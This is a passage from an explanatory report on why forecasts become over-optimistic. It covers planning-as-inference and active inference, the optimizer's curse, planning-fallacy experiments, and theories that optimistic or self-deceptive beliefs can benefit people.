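The 0.94 would be a sensible answer for a historian who knew that someone had taken the risk and succeeded, but it is a terrible forecast for someone who hasn't yet acted.

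Levine attributes the mistake to the planner in effect assuming that it can influence the dynamics (how the world responds to its actions), subject to a penalty for departing from the true ones. With a 0.94 chance of winning, the gamble would be worth 4.71 on average. The penalty for raising the believed chance from 0.10 to 0.94 is 1.96, which leaves a score of about 2.76, well above the safe act's 1.

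This is the same distortion that Burgh and Melo derived for a person who enjoys hopeful expectations but incurs a penalty for straying from the evidence, when the penalty δ is set to 1. Levine's planner doesn't enjoy anything, so a mind could produce the belief we would expect from wishful thinking just by using the wrong method of calculation.

The distortion doesn't always change the decision. If the gamble paid 2.5 instead of 5, the safe act would keep about 56% of the weight. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) found a similar pattern in simulations. Agents that gave exponential weight to good outcomes slowly took up a losing gamble when the rare gain was large enough compared with the frequent loss, but not in the standard gambling task. Agents that were optimistic only about their own later actions avoided the losing gamble. Assuming that one will choose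 well later is reasonable because one controls those choices, unlike chance outcomes.

### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair is to require that the dynamics stay as they were before the planner assumed success. Only the probabilities of its actions may change. The planner then scores each act by its average reward, 1 for the safe one and 0.5 for the risky one, and gives the risky act a weight of

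exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.38

The predicted probability of the good result stays at 0.10. Modelling is formally separate from valuation because rewards affect P(a), the probability of each action, but not P(s′ | s, a), the predicted probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

The repaired planner still chooses the risky act 38% of the time because this framework is designed to spread choices over several actions, favouring the better ones. If every reward were ten times larger, it would choose the risky act less than 1% of the time. The unrepaired planner would become even more overoptimistic, choosing the risky act almost always and predicting an almost certain win.

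*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids this optimism by inferring which policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, to follow, and favouring policies with higher expected returns. It does this without an imaginary success event. An expected return averages over good and bad luck, so a lucky outcome raises a policy's rating only in proportion to its probability.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare several standard kinds of inference and conclude that the ones researchers had used for planning are adequate only when chance plays a small part. They treat planning as a separate kind of inference and give it an adjustable appetite for risk, λ. An act's score is

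(1/λ) × log E[exp(λR)]

where R is the total reward and E is the average over possible results. At λ = 1 the gamble scores 2.76, as before. As λ approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary average of 0.5. In this example, the safe act wins whenever λ is below about 0.3.

A planner that takes the gamble might therefore have accurate beliefs and an unusual love of risk. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) show in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* that one can often move a feature of an agent between its probabilities and its values without changing what it chooses. Someone who knew that the chance of winning was 0.10, but valued a reward of 5 at 148 and a reward of 1 at 2.72, would give the two acts the same scores as in the table. Tsakas raised this difficulty about inferring beliefs from choices. To tell the two planners apart, we would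 need their forecasts of the chance of winning, which are 0.10 for the risk-lover and 0.94 for the optimist.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) points out that even the repaired planner's weights aren't beliefs about which action is best. In the paper's example, the first action gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. An agent with many turns ahead should try the second action early, because one try would reveal which reward it gives. This action has a 50% chance of being best, but its average reward is 0, so with 100 actions the planner would give it a weight of only about 0.4%. Fixing the dynamics removes the planner's false optimism, but the planner still doesn't account for the value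 of learning what an action does.

### What happens when machines plan this way

The same mistake appears in systems that learn by imitating successful records. A Decision Transformer learns from past episodes which actions went with which total rewards, then chooses actions that went with high ones. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a game in which such agents fail even with unlimited data. One action always gives a reward of 1, and two others are gambles. The episodes with the highest rewards come from lucky gamblers, so an agent that imitates them learns to gamble, and more data only makes the imitation more accurate. An analyst who studied only colleagues who had finished huge reports alone would make the same mistake.

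In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) tested planners with and without a correction for this kind of optimism. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and could see only the nine squares around it. The uncorrected planner succeeded in 4 of 100 attempts and the corrected one in 89. But the researchers attribute the failures to the planner coordinating the steps poorly, so the gap may not measure the effect of optimism in particular.

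Planners that assume success aren't always reckless, and correcting their optimism doesn't always improve their results. In a second task, where results depended more on chance, the agent could settle for a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1, but it needed to visit a cue to learn which goal was the right one. The uncorrected planner took the safe reward every time. The corrected planner took more risks but never visited the cue, and it averaged only 0.18. A third version, which also gave the planner credit for gathering information, always visited the cue and always reached the right goal.

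There is no direct evidence that human brains plan by this sort of inference, but some commenters on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* think they do something like it. One suggested that the brain is sloppy about labelling which probabilities it controls. The person playing *Civilization* late at night expects to keep playing and insists on not being tired tomorrow, which is possible only if staying up doesn't make her tired. She should treat the link between staying up and tiredness as fixed and change her plan. But if her brain labels that link as something it controls, she may instead come to believe that staying up won't make her tired.

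Another commenter thought this confusion should be common in any system that uses one network to fill in whatever information is missing. Given a wanted result, such a network can infer a movement, which is planning, or infer what it is seeing, which is wishful thinking. Nothing in the network marks the second inference as an error.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, takes this idea furthest. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explains that, on this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can change its model or act to make the prediction come true. If someone predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea but finds her hand empty, she can abandon the prediction or pick up the cup.

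The theory represents preferences as expectations. For example, Kulveit suggests that evolution gave people a fixed expectation of normal body temperature. When they get cold, the expectation doesn't change, so they have to act to make it true. Over time they also learn to expect to be wearing a sweater on cold days, and this expectation works like a goal.

Filan objected that we should change a belief when it doesn't match the world, but change the world when it doesn't match a desire. Suppose someone predicts that she will see her hand holding a cup, and there is a photograph of exactly that beside her. She could make her prediction come true by looking at the photograph, so something has to make her reach for the cup instead.

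Kulveit replied that a still photograph wouldn't fit the rest of what she knows. He said that perceiving and acting differ mainly at the edge of the nervous system, where muscles can move to match a prediction and light receptors can't. He also accepted that the theory predicts some wishful thinking by default. For example, someone hoping to meet a friend might be quicker to see the friend's face in a crowd. He thought that human brains have some trouble separating wishes from expectations, and that this could explain many of the biases that psychologists list separately.

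Other defenders say that the theory keeps beliefs and preferences apart. *Active Inference* (2026) describes beliefs as representing how things are, and preferences as a separate set of probabilities that favour some sensations over others. The agent uses both to choose its actions. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, allows that one could read a reward as the logarithm of such a probability, or the reverse. On this version, calling a preference an "expectation" is mostly a matter of notation. Perception can stay accurate because the agent works out its present situation from its observations, and uses its preferences to judge the outcomes its plans would lead to.

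This defence is sound as long as the calculation keeps predictions and preferences apart, but giving them separate symbols isn't enough. All of the planners that Nuijten and colleagues built had separate terms for the two, including the one that succeeded 4% of the time. If a planner multiplies these terms and treats the result as a forecast, that forecast will still be too optimistic.

In a different criticism, *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) argues that one version of active inference is just a special case of planning as inference, and questions whether it is wise to write preferences as a desired distribution of outcomes. Part of the usual active inference score measures how far a plan's predicted outcomes are from the desired distribution, so it partly rewards varied outcomes, whether or not they are good. In the earlier example, if the safe act yielded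 0.8 instead of 1, this part of the score would slightly favour the gamble, even though the gamble is still worth only 0.5 on average and the agent knows its chance of winning is 0.10.

The defenders seem to be describing two different theories. If preferences are expectations in name only, active inference can avoid wishful thinking, but then it doesn't explain why people are prone to it. Kulveit's version does explain it, but seems to predict too much of it. Anyone defending that version would need to explain why wishes have almost no effect, on average, on the probabilities people state for random draws when they can see the odds.

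### Must a thermostat expect its set point?

A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* who designs control systems for a living argued that nobody can avoid this mixture. The argument runs as follows:

1. A good temperature controller keeps a running estimate of the temperature and adjusts the heat accordingly.
2. If it expected the temperature to end up below the set point (the temperature it is meant to maintain), it would add heat. If it expected the temperature to end up above the set point, it would reduce the heat.
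3. So whatever output it settles on, it must expect the temperature to reach the set point, unless the heater is already at its limit.
4. People who pursue goals are controllers too, so they can't try to win without expecting to win.

Another commenter replied that a controller choosing its output by prediction must first predict what each possible output would do. If it predicted that every output would reach the set point, it would have no way to choose between them.

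The engineer answered that most controllers never make such comparisons. Thermometers are slow, and a controller may have to adjust the heat many times before it gets a good reading. So it works from a single running forecast and keeps adjusting the heat to make the forecast equal the set point.

A small example shows how both could be right about the controller. Suppose a tub of water will be at 67 degrees in a minute with the heater off, and full power would add 5 degrees. The set point is 70. At a fraction u of full power, the temperature in a minute will be

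67 + 5u

The controller doesn't have to try different values of u. It can divide the missing 3 degrees by 5, set the heater to 0.6, and predict 70 because it has found a setting that leads to 70. This calculation still relies on conditional predictions, since the 5 is the number of degrees each unit of u adds and so implies a temperature for every value of u. If the 5 is wrong, the controller will miss its target.

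Now suppose that full power adds only 2 degrees, so the heater can reach at most 69. A controller with an accurate model of the heater will run it at full power and predict 69. This brings the temperature as close to 70 as possible, and the controller doesn't have to predict 70 to do it. A controller whose model still assumes that full power adds 5 degrees will keep wrongly predicting 70. As the engineer points out, it may also damage a heater by pushing it past its safe limit.

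The argument therefore fails at the fourth step. The third step describes what controllers expect after they have chosen an output, when their goal is within reach. It doesn't follow that an agent must expect success in order to choose, or when the goal may be out of reach. The analyst can work as hard as possible on a report that she has a 0.3 chance of finishing.

In such cases, the engineer says, someone who accepts that she will probably lose has stopped trying to win and started trying to do something else, such as score as many points as possible. This makes the fourth step true by definition, so we can no longer learn anything from it about what people have to believe. The advice behind it is still useful. A player who aims to make the best move available can hear that she will probably lose without changing what she does, so she has less reason to resist the news.

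The other commenter also doubted that a controller with a wrong figure for its heater is reasoning in a motivated way. It only lacks the correct information, whereas a person engaged in motivated reasoning sets aside something she would normally take into account. The engineer replied that one can tell the difference by pointing out the mistake and seeing whether the person accepts the correction or gets annoyed and avoids it. This is a reasonable test, but a thermostat can't get annoyed at a correction or avoid it, so it is a poor model of what the engineer wanted to explain.

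Explanations based on planning also don't account for optimism in people who have nothing to plan, such as the football fans and the participants in the shock experiments. Reasoning backward from a goal could explain much of people's optimism about their own projects, but their optimism about events beyond their control probably has another source.

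## Why the plan that looks best tends to disappoint

The analyst could also become too optimistic by making careful, unbiased estimates and then acting on the highest one. Suppose she thinks of ten ways to finish the report alone, such as dropping the appendix or working late on Wednesday. Each would really give her a 0.3 chance of finishing by Friday. Her estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest of the ten will be about 0.53 on average, which is enough for her to turn down the extension. Her wish to finish led her to pick the plan with the highest estimate, but it didn't raise any of the estimates.

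*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and argued that professional decision analysts don't take it seriously enough.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose plan i has true value μᵢ and estimated value Vᵢ, and every estimate is unbiased, so the average of Vᵢ is μᵢ. Let b be the plan with the highest true value, and c the plan the planner chooses because it has the highest estimate.

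1. The chosen plan has the highest estimate, so V_c is at least as high as V_b.
2. The average of V_b is μ_b, so the average of V_c is at least μ_b.
3. No plan is really better than b, so μ_b is at least as high as the average of μ_c.

Putting these together gives

E[V_c] ≥ μ_b ≥ E[μ_c]

On average, then, the chosen plan's estimated value is at least as high as its true value. The two averages are equal only if errors never change which plan ranks first. This holds whether or not the errors are independent or normally distributed.

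The size of the effect depends on details such as the number of plans compared. Suppose all the plans are truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A planner with one plan will be right on average. With two plans, the better-looking one will seem to be worth 0.56 on average. The best-looking of three will seem to be worth 0.85, and the best-looking of ten 1.54. So a planner who considers more alternatives should expect to be more disappointed by the one she picks, though she may still gain from looking if some of them are really better.

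Errors affect the choice less when the plans' true values are further apart. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time, and her average disappointment is 0.54. When they are three standard deviations apart, she picks the best one 98% of the time, and her average disappointment falls to 0.07. These disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave them as 0.22 and 0.00 because of a mistake in the simulation, which a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out.

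### How far to mark down an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner knew about such plans beforehand. Suppose the true values of plans like these have an average of m and a standard deviation of τ, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ. If both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives a corrected estimate of

m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

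If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the fraction is one half, and the planner should move each estimate halfway back to m. For example, if plans like the analyst's succeed 30% of the time, an estimate of 0.6 becomes 0.45. Working alone is then worth 45 to her and the extension is worth 50, so she should ask for the extension. If the plans all had the same true chance of success, τ would be zero and she should move every estimate back to 0.3.

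When all the estimates are equally reliable, this correction doesn't change their order. The plan with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but the planner should expect less from it. When some estimates are less reliable, the order can change. Suppose the analyst puts a familiar plan at 0.5, with a typical error of only 0.05, and an untried plan at 0.6, with a typical error of 0.15. If the true chances have a standard deviation of 0.15, the correction lowers the familiar plan to 0.48 and the untried one to 0.45, so she should prefer the familiar plan.

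Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism". It is only as good as the figures for m, τ and σ, and an analyst who believed most of her plans succeed would hardly mark her estimate down. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who published a similar paper in 2007, notes that both that paper and Smith and Winkler's use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the planner can learn these figures from the whole group of options instead of assuming them.

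### How to tell this from wishful thinking

The optimizer's curse differs from wishful thinking because the analyst would have made the same ten estimates if she had been hoping to fail. Someone looking for the plan most likely to fail would pick the lowest estimate, and would be too pessimistic about it for the same reason. But an observer who sees only the chosen plans, their forecasts and their results will find that the forecasts err in the direction people wanted, as they would if wishful thinking were the cause.

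The estimates for the rejected plans would help to distinguish the effect of selection from wishful thinking. With three equally good plans, selection makes the chosen estimate too high by 0.85 on average and leaves the other two too low by about 0.42 each, so the errors cancel out. If the analyst's wish to finish by Friday biases her, it should raise her estimates for every plan that ends with a finished report, including those she rejects. She would have to write the estimates down before choosing, since she might grow fond of the plan she chooses.

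An experimenter could also assign one of the ten plans at random, which would remove the effect of selection but not of the wish. Or a colleague who was just as keen for her to finish could estimate her chosen plan without seeing her own estimate. If selection alone had caused the error, the colleague's estimate should be about right on average. This test fails if both rely on the same mistake, such as a wrong date for the sales figures.

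### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know similar tasks have taken longer. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979, and Wiese and colleagues cite evidence of it in personal, academic and work tasks.

Selection could explain a good deal of this when someone chooses among projects or suppliers. Suppose ten contractors would each take 100 days to do a job, and their estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 20 days. The shortest estimate will be about 69 days on average. A client who accepts it can expect the job to overrun by about 31 days, or 45%, even though the contractors' estimates weren't optimistic on average.

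In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that students underestimate how long they will take to finish assignments, even though they didn't pick those assignments for looking quick. They proposed that people focus on their plan for the current task and neglect their experience of similar tasks.

Desire might also contribute, since most people want to get their work over with. In 1997, Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald published two studies of this possibility, which Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2008) describe in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*. The first was a telephone survey about tax returns. People who expected a refund, and so had a reason to file early, finished an average of 12 days later than they had predicted, compared with 4 days for people who expected to owe money. The two groups filed at about the same time,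 and the 3-day difference between them wasn't statistically significant. But the refunds weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The second study was an experiment with anagrams. Students first did two practice puzzles, which took 5 to 7 minutes each, and then predicted how long the next would take. Without any bonus, they predicted about 6.3 minutes and took 6.4. With a bonus for finishing quickly, they predicted about 4.1 minutes and took 5.4. A third group could earn the speed bonus plus up to $4 for an accurate prediction. They predicted about 5.8 minutes and took 5.5. (Brunnermeier and colleagues read the figures for the two groups with bonuses off a graph, so they are approximate.)

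Byram found something similar in 1997 with origami. A speed bonus reduced the median prediction from 7.8 to 5.0 minutes, and the median actual time from 8.8 to 7.8. In both experiments, the bonus made people about a minute faster but shortened their predictions by more than two minutes. People work harder for a bonus, so it was reasonable for them to predict a time about a minute shorter, and only the rest of the reduction could be wishful thinking.

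It might also be a change in what people meant by their answers. MacDonald's 1995 master's thesis, *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, cites evidence that people who will be paid for doing well treat a question about their future performance as a question about their goal. A student who says "four minutes" may be stating a target she doubts she will hit. This is like the biased guessing in the card experiments.

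MacDonald's own results make the effect of the bonus look less secure. In her first experiment, with 60 students, prizes of $25 for the three fastest had no detectable effect on predictions, but students who could win them didn't report caring more about speed than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with 120 students, paid people for beating their own earlier times. Among students who knew those times, the bonus reduced the average prediction from 7.7 to 5.0 minutes, but it also reduced their actual time from 7.3 to 5.5. It had no significant effect on the gap between predicted and actual times. These experiments are all about thirty years old, and a large replication that asked separately for a target and a forecast would be very useful.

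### People who ignore their own worst cases

If people are too optimistic because they consider only one way the work could go, imagining a worse way should help. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tested this in five experiments (*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, 2000).

In the first study, each of 78 students described a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for completing an assignment due within three weeks, then predicted when they would really finish. The type of scenario did not significantly affect their predictions. On average they expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline, but they finished almost exactly on it. None expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did. Outside raters gave the realistic scenarios 7.4 out of 10 for optimism, much closer to the best cases (8.5) than to the worst (2.7).

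Writing both a best and a worst case didn't help either, whichever one students wrote first. In that experiment, students said they would finish 3.0 days early if everything went well and 0.4 days early if everything went badly. They finished about 0.7 days early, much closer to the worst case than to the best.

Perhaps people ignored their worst cases because they found them far-fetched. In the fourth experiment, 98 students each had to write a story about doing their tax return. The story had to be either optimistic (they posted the return on April 2) or pessimistic (they posted it on the April 30 deadline), and either plausible or implausible. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story predicted that they would finish 19 days early, compared with 12 days for those who wrote an implausible one. With pessimistic stories, plausibility made no significant difference (14 days and 16 days).

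In the fifth experiment, another 98 students each read one of these stories and predicted when its writer would finish. They expected the writers of optimistic stories to finish 22 days early and the writers of pessimistic ones 6 days early. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that the writers, unlike the readers, had a motive to disregard bad prospects.

I think this is weaker evidence of desire than it looks. Someone who makes up a disaster because an experimenter asked for one hasn't learned anything about her tax return, so she has little reason to change her prediction. The readers knew the writers had followed instructions, but let the stories influence them anyway. They had no optimistic bias on average only because their errors cancelled out. Readers of optimistic stories expected people to finish about 9 days earlier than they actually did, and readers of pessimistic stories expected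 them to finish about 7 days later. So part of the difference between writers and readers comes from the readers' mistakes. The writers' uneven response to plausibility fits a motive better, but it was only just statistically significant.

### How much each cause contributes

The evidence seems strongest for neglect of past cases. In another of the 1994 studies by Buehler and colleagues, asking people to recall how long similar tasks had taken did little to reduce the bias. The bias largely disappeared when people also had to say when they would finish if this task were typical, and describe how that could happen. Newby-Clark and colleagues point out that this instruction made people both use their past and imagine a later finish. Since imagining a later finish had no effect in their own experiments, using the past probably made the difference. Reference-class forecasting applies the same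 idea by starting from the record of similar projects.

But people who neglect their past results haven't always forgotten them. MacDonald had told the students in her first experiment their times on two earlier puzzles, and 43% of them explained why those times didn't apply to the next one. In her second experiment, students with a bonus for accuracy were more likely to average their past times, while those with a bonus for speed were more likely to dismiss them and expect to improve. If this is right, desire works partly by causing neglect, so we can't divide the error into separate shares for each. It would also explain why paying for accuracy helped with the anagrams, where students had past times to consult, but not in most of the shock and money experiments.

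Other errors can arise without any desire for an outcome. *On the psychology of self-prediction* discusses the role of people's current intentions. Someone who firmly intends to do her taxes tonight may be so sure of the intention that she ignores what could get in the way. Bayesian correction can also produce errors that look like bias, because moving every estimate toward an average makes people overestimate quick tasks and underestimate slow ones. In one study, people overestimated how long four out of five small errands and chores would take. In another, they predicted 48 minutes to assemble a computer stand and took 76. Brunnermeier and colleagues doubt that Bayesian correction fully explains these errors, because many of the tasks were familiar or rehearsed. It also can't explain the effect of the speed bonus, since everyone in those experiments had the same kind of puzzle.

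Selection is the hardest to measure because the experiments didn't record how many ways of doing an assignment the students considered. The students didn't choose their assignments, but they may have thought of several ways to do them and described the quickest. A realistic plan would then resemble a best case even if they had judged each way fairly. They might equally have thought of only one way and left out the obstacles.

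An experiment could separate the causes better by asking everyone to forecast how long a task would take with each of the same five methods. Half the participants would then choose a method, and the other half would receive one at random. The experimenters would also vary the bonus for speed and whether people saw their past times. The difference in forecast error between chosen and assigned methods would measure the influence of selection. The effect of the bonus on forecasts for assigned methods would measure the influence of desire, provided that the forecasts specified how hard the person would work.

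## Whether biased beliefs can be worth having

This report has so far treated the analyst's inflated 0.6 as a mistake because it leads her to turn down the extension. But some economists and psychologists think beliefs like hers often do people more good than harm. Their claim could mean that the bias evolved because it helped our ancestors, that it benefits people today, or that its benefits justify the belief. Each could be true without the others.

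### The pleasure of looking forward

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, argue that the best beliefs to have are usually a little too optimistic. They start from three premises:

1. People get pleasure now from expecting good things later.
2. They act on the same beliefs that they enjoy, so optimism makes their decisions worse.
3. The best beliefs are the ones that make a person happiest on average over her life, counting the pleasure of looking forward as well as what actually happens to her.

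Suppose someone has accurate beliefs and chooses well. If she becomes slightly more optimistic, she enjoys the extra hope straight away. Her choice may change slightly, but that leaves her almost no worse off, because options close to the best one are nearly as good. So the first bit of optimism does her more good than harm.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. An agent has a 0.5 chance of winning a prize worth 1. She can also stake an amount x on winning, which gains her x if she wins and loses her x if she doesn't. Staking x costs her x²/2 either way. If she believes her chance is b, the stake that looks best to her is

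x = 2b − 1

An accurate agent would stake nothing. An agent with belief b expects to end up with b + x²/2, but on average she will get 0.5 − x²/2. If we give what she expects a weight of 0.2, her well-being is

W = 0.5 − x²/2 + 0.2 × (b + x²/2)

This is highest when she believes her chance is 0.5625 and stakes 0.125. Compared with an accurate agent, she gains about 0.014 from anticipation and loses about 0.008 from the worse stake.

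The answer depends heavily on the weight of 0.2 given to anticipation. Brunnermeier and Parker weight all periods equally, although an earlier version of their paper used a weighted average. In this example, giving anticipation the same weight as the outcome would make complete certainty the best belief, because the pleasure of expecting the stake to pay off would exactly cancel its cost. The answer also depends on the prize. Without it, the agent would have only the stake to look forward to, and with a weight of 0.2 her best belief would be the accurate one. Brunnermeier and Parker mention a similar exception, for an investment that is equally likely to do well or badly and gains nothing on average.

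Their model can explain why people who are otherwise careful with money buy lottery tickets. In the model, people with the same evidence can also disagree. In one example, an asset has a 0.75 chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of investors buy it and put that chance at 0.82, while the other 22% bet against it and put the chance at 0.38. Everyone is too hopeful about their own bet.

The model predicts that people will be less biased when mistakes have worse consequences for them. Engelmann and colleagues tested a similar trade-off in their shock and money experiments, and larger prizes for accuracy did little to reduce bias unless they led people to get better evidence. This counts against the idea that people weigh the pleasure of each belief against the harm it may do them, though hope may still be pleasant.

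Nobody could follow the argument as advice, either. To work out that 0.5625 is the best belief, the agent has to know her real chance is 0.5. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this problem by assuming that the process is unconscious and that people don't know their beliefs are biased. Even if they are right, the model shows only that a person may be lucky to have the bias, not that she could decide to have it.

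### Persuading other people

The analyst might also gain from her 0.6 if she had to convince her manager to let her work alone. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helped them deceive others. Someone who believes what she is saying doesn't show the signs of a conscious liar or spend mental effort on lying, and others may punish her less if they find out she was wrong. Overrating themselves can also help people socially outside any particular deception, because it lets them show more confidence than they should have.

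This can explain why the bias evolved only if people gained from persuading others of falsehoods and sincere belief made them better at it. Those gains must also have outweighed the harm from acting on their own false beliefs.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested the account with 288 participants in Munich. Everyone took a ten-minute intelligence test and was compared with others in a group of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two, under a payment scheme that made it best to be honest.

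Two of every four people are in the top two, so unbiased answers should average about 50%. People who expected to be interviewed averaged 62.0%, and the others averaged 57.8%. The difference was barely statistically significant, and excluding one very pessimistic person from the comparison group made it non-significant. But a follow-up experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

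The chance to persuade someone raised people's confidence by four to six points, but the comparison groups were too confident even without it. They may have learned from everyday life to expect an audience, or their overconfidence may have had another source. The follow-up also tested for other motives, including the pleasure of expecting success, and found no evidence for them.

To find out whether confidence helped, the researchers varied it at random. Each interviewee saw a coloured ball that had a three in four chance of correctly indicating whether they were in the top two. Some balls were misleading, so interviewees who had done equally well could differ in confidence. In the interview, they said only one sentence, which gave their chance of being in the top two. Each extra point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points. Most of this effect remained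 after the researchers allowed for the stated percentage, so interviewers seem to have picked up on something else, such as how interviewees looked or sounded.

This is good evidence that believing in oneself can help persuade others, but the benefit looks small. At that rate, the extra 4.2 points of confidence in the main experiment would raise an interviewer's estimate by only about 1.3 points. In sessions where interviewers first had a short lesson in spotting lies, confidence didn't seem to help at all, but a fault in the random feedback makes those sessions hard to interpret.

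The interviews were also a competition, since each interviewer could give top rankings to only two of the four people. If all four became more confident by the same amount, their chances of winning would stay the same, but their beliefs would be less accurate. A bias can therefore help an individual without helping people in general.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more than a comparison group whose goal was to be accurate, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to produce good news. This support is useful but not fully independent, because von Hippel co-wrote the paper.

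The finding about biased searching also helps answer an old objection to the idea of self-deception, that people can't deceive themselves into believing something while knowing it is false. Bandura (2011) makes this point in *Self-deception: A paradox revisited*. Someone who avoids finding out her score doesn't know it, so she can sincerely believe that she did well. Bandura accepts that people keep themselves uninformed in this way, but he denies that a biased search shows they knew the truth.

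### Keeping up one's effort

Confidence could also help by making people try harder. In an earlier version of their paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) cite a model by Bénabou and Tirole in which confidence helps people overcome self-control problems, and one by Compte and Postlewaite in which it improves their performance. These arguments assume that people would otherwise do less than is good for them, and that a more hopeful belief would lead them to do enough.

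Suppose that working late would raise the analyst's chance of finishing from 0.3 to 0.5. Success is worth 100 to her, so the extra work is worth 20. The sleep she would lose is worth 15, so working late is worthwhile. But when the evening comes, she is tired and the sleep seems worth 25, so she goes home. If she wrongly believed that working late would raise her chance to 0.6, the extra work would seem worth 30, and she would stay and be better off by 5.

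Her mistake helps because it makes her overestimate what the extra work would achieve. If she believed that she had a 0.6 chance whether or not she worked late, she would have no reason to stay. So anyone who argues that confidence sustains effort has to specify what the person is confident about, and explain why she needs a false belief when she could get the same benefit by promising a colleague to stay until nine.

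A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* defends some false confidence as a cure for indecision. When two options are almost equally good, going back and forth between them can be worse than choosing either. The commenter found that avoiding motivated reasoning led to spending much more time undecided. This seems a real problem, but someone who knows the options are nearly equal could toss a coin and stick with the result. A false belief would be useful mainly to people who can't stick with a choice they know was arbitrary.

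### When one mistake costs more than another

Failing to notice a disease can be much worse than worrying about one you don't have. If people are bound to make some mistakes, it may be better to lean toward the less harmful kind. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, discusses a well-known version of this argument, Error Management Theory. On this theory, men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest because wrongly assuming interest was less harmful for ancestral men than for ancestral women, so men with the bias left more descendants.

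This argument can also favour expecting the worst, rather than wishful thinking, when missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm.

It also doesn't show that people need biased beliefs. Suppose a woman would lose 100 units of welfare if she had a disease and it was missed, and 5 by taking a test that would prevent this. If she puts her chance of having the disease at 10%, she expects to lose 10 without the test and 5 with it, so she should take it, even though she believes she is probably healthy. If the high stakes raised her estimate to 60%, she would still take the test, but she would be counting the stakes twice, and might also agree to a risky treatment that makes sense only for people who are probably ill.

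A bias may be more useful to a mind that can't make this calculation and acts only on whether it thinks a danger is present. Evolution could have led such a mind to believe in a danger on little evidence. But such a bias could harm people who can weigh probabilities.

Rigoli describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people read about a child who often picked and ate apples in an orchard where some were deadly. The readers estimated the chance that the child would pick a poisonous one. Some read that the father couldn't stop the child, and others read that he could put up a fence if their estimate persuaded him to. The second group gave higher estimates, though the orchard was equally dangerous in both versions.

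The usual explanation is that underestimating the danger mattered only when someone could prevent it. But participants in the second group also had a reason to exaggerate, because a high estimate might get the fence built. They may have given a higher estimate than they believed, much as people in the card experiments may have guessed the outcome they wanted. Paying participants for accurate private estimates would help rule this out.

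### Rigoli's model of choosing a belief

Rigoli proposes that people unconsciously choose their beliefs by weighing how likely each one is against the value of accepting it. The process has two stages. In the first, the mind uses Bayes' rule to combine what it already thought about a hypothesis H with a new observation O:

P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

Plain Bayesian updating ends here. In Rigoli's second stage, the mind works out the value of accepting each hypothesis. With two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, the value of accepting A is

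V(A) = V(A, H₁) × P(H₁ | O) + V(A, H₂) × P(H₂ | O)

V(A, H₁) is how good it would be to accept A if H₁ were true. The person consciously believes whichever hypothesis has the higher V(A), and her confidence is the difference between the two values.

In Rigoli's example, someone is deciding whether to believe in climate change. After the first stage, its probability is 0.2. Accepting it would be worth 10 if it were true and 2 if it were false, so the value of accepting it is

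10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6

If calling climate change a hoax is worth only 2, she will believe in climate change with a confidence of 1.6, even though she unconsciously estimates that it is probably not happening. The chief executive of an oil company would lose a lot of business by wrongly accepting climate change, so the same evidence could lead him to the opposite belief.

Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the reward for believing is infinite if God exists. Pascal was recommending a way to decide what to believe, whereas Rigoli suggests that people already do something similar without knowing it.

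According to Rigoli, the model doesn't predict that people will believe whatever they hope is true. Finishing the report would be worth 100 to the analyst whether or not she had expected to finish. This adds the same amount to the value of both beliefs, so her choice between them depends instead on the difference that believing makes.

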